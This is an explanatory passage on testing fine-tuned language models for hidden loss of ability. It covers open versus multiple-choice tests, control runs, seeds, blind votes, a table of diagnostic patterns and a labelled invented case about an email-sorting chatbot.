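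Domingues and colleagues argue that lost ability explains little of the misalignment, because the models trained on bad answers lost only 1.4 points of ability on average and the controls gained 0.1. Their argument is convincing for the average, but less so for a model like Qwen3-8B, whose ability score didn't reflect whatever had happened to its replies. They also trained each combination only once, so they couldn't measure the effect of the seed.

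Agreement between judges doesn't guarantee that they are right either. The two judges agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.80) but less well with a person's labels (about 0.6), partly because the person had labelled a deliberately difficult sample.

The choice of control affects the result. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on strange but harmless data, and the judge still rated 5.9% of coherent replies as misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art and 4.5% after training on toilet humour. Good ordinary answers are the better control for measuring the effect of the new answers, while strange but harmless ones help show how much of an effect comes from strangeness alone.

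Controls also help test repairs. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos used reinforcement learning to stop their Greek model from omitting the answer line, the share of responses without one fell from 24% to 2.5%. A control trained with random rewards hardly changed, so extra training alone didn't cause the drop.

### What to run first

The plan below is inferred from these separate studies and has not been validated. None of the studies ran every step on both a parent model and a fine-tuned model whose damage was already known.

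The easiest step is for a developer to send fifty ordinary requests to both models and read the replies side by side. Chandak and colleagues' graders needed a little over a minute per answer, so reading the hundred replies would take about two hours. It would have exposed the one-letter replies almost immediately.

The next test gives the model several hundred questions in both closed and open form, using answer matching to mark the open answers. The questions have to make sense without their options, so preparing them takes some work, but running them is cheap. In Chandak and colleagues' comparison of 17 models, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when they saw options. The developer should save every result and count answer flips by topic as well as calculating averages, using Harmon and colleagues' correction for lucky guesses on the closed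 questions.

If there is time for only one kind of test, the open-ended test is the one to keep. *ShortOPD* (2026) reports that two pruned models averaged 51% and 69% on multiple-choice tests, but 17% and 16% on tests with written answers. The 18-point gap between the models shrank to one point when they had to write.

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, offer some guidance on which questions would reveal a loss earliest. They damaged eight instruction-tuned models in seven ways, including pruning, and tested them on 16 tasks in four formats. In their formula, a model keeps a share $e^{-nh}$ of its original accuracy above chance, where $h$ is the strength of the damage and $n$ is the fragility of the task and format. Under compression, $n$ was typically 1.4 times as large for writing a short answer as for choosing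 from options, and 6.5 times as large for writing the answer twice in a fixed template. By this formula, a model that keeps 90% of its accuracy above chance when choosing should keep about 86% when writing a short answer and only 50% when writing it twice. Models also failed on facts with rare answers before facts with common ones.

Fine-tuning may not produce the same order, and even in these models the order didn't hold reliably for long answers. Still, it seems sensible to include some questions about obscure facts and one task with a strict format. A failure on the strict task is only a warning, because after random damage most replies that broke the template still contained the right answer.

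If the open answers have got worse, the developer can add solved examples, sample several answers and reword the prompts, none of which needs training or voters. The original model should get the same changes, because some failures happen by chance and disappear on a second try. When Wen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question that a model had failed, the pruned model recovered 31.4% of its failures, but the original also recovered 19.5%.

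Extra training runs take much more compute, at least for a large model, and are mainly worth doing to find the cause of a loss or decide whether to train again. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that one small Llama model's harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Two or three seeds and a harmless control are a reasonable minimum, though that is too few seeds to detect a small effect.

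Blind votes on fresh prompts should usually come last because they need the most people. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) suggests first estimating the strength of the preference from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes, but an estimate from 50 votes has a margin of error of 14 points either way. It is safer to decide in advance the smallest preference that would matter.

Lee also shows that concentrating votes on certain kinds of prompt helps only if the models differ mainly on those prompts, which was seldom the case in public arena data. If the cheap tests point to damage in one area, it would be worth paying for a separate batch of votes on new prompts from that area, alongside a batch on ordinary requests.

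A developer with one day and no budget for voters should read the fifty pairs and run the questions in both forms. They can leave out solved examples and rewordings until something looks wrong.

### Reading the pattern

Each result is ambiguous alone, but some combinations point to a likely cause:

| Pattern | Likeliest explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Closed score steady, open answers worse | The model can still pick answers but no longer writes them, or it words them differently | Add solved examples, sample several answers, read the failures |
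| Closed score lower, but solved examples restore it | Format loss, or the model treats the questions as its new task | Mark the original replies leniently and see what the wrong ones were trying to do |
| Closed score higher, but the parent wins the votes | Practice with options hides a loss, or voters dislike the new style | Ask the same questions without options and check the facts in the losing answers |
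| Closed score, open answers and votes all worse, and examples don't help | Lost knowledge or comprehension, or an unlucky training run | Train with another seed, then with a lower learning rate |
| Average steady, but most lost answers are on one topic | Gains elsewhere hide a loss on that topic | Write new questions on the topic, each in several wordings |
| Usual wording fine, reworded prompts worse | The model depends more on familiar wording | Try more rewordings, then vary the prompts in the training data |
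| Harmless control worse by about as much | The training settings or prompts did the damage, not the new answers | Train more gently or for less time |

Real results may fit two rows at once. EMERGE also shows an exception to the fourth row. Models trained on incorrect legal advice lost an average of 10.6 points on ARC but only 0.3 on IFEval. They may have forgotten some science or learned to give wrong answers, and either could produce the same ARC score.

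### An invented case

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot to sort customers' emails into four categories, with a single letter as the reply. It tests the parent and the new version on 400 general questions:

| Test | Parent right | Fine-tuned right | Lost | Gained | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 320 | 328 | 24 | 32 | +2.0 ± 3.7 |
| Open | 248 | 192 | 76 | 20 | −14.0 ± 4.6 |
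| Open, with solved examples | 256 | 232 | 48 | 24 | −6.0 ± 4.1 |

The closed score alone would have reassured the company. Together, the closed and open scores match the first row of the table of patterns, so the company adds solved examples to the prompts for both models. The gap shrinks from 14 points to 6, which means the new model can still produce many of the missing answers when the prompt includes solved examples.

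To find the cause, the company trains a control on the same emails with the same settings, but with replies that name the category in a full sentence. The control gets 244 of the open questions right without examples, almost as many as the parent. With a second seed, the letter-trained model scores 47% and the control 60%, compared with 48% and 61% the first time. The emails and training settings can't explain the gap, so the one-letter replies are the likely cause.

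The control sorts emails just as well, so the company decides to release it instead. Before the release, the company collects blind votes comparing the control with the parent on 200 fresh prompts. The parent wins 96, the control wins 88, and 16 are ties. The parent's share of the decisive votes is 52%, give or take 7 points, so users might slightly prefer the control or might prefer the parent by as much as 59–41. If even a 55–45 preference for the parent would be a problem, the company needs about 1,050 decisive votes to have a 90% chance of detecting it.
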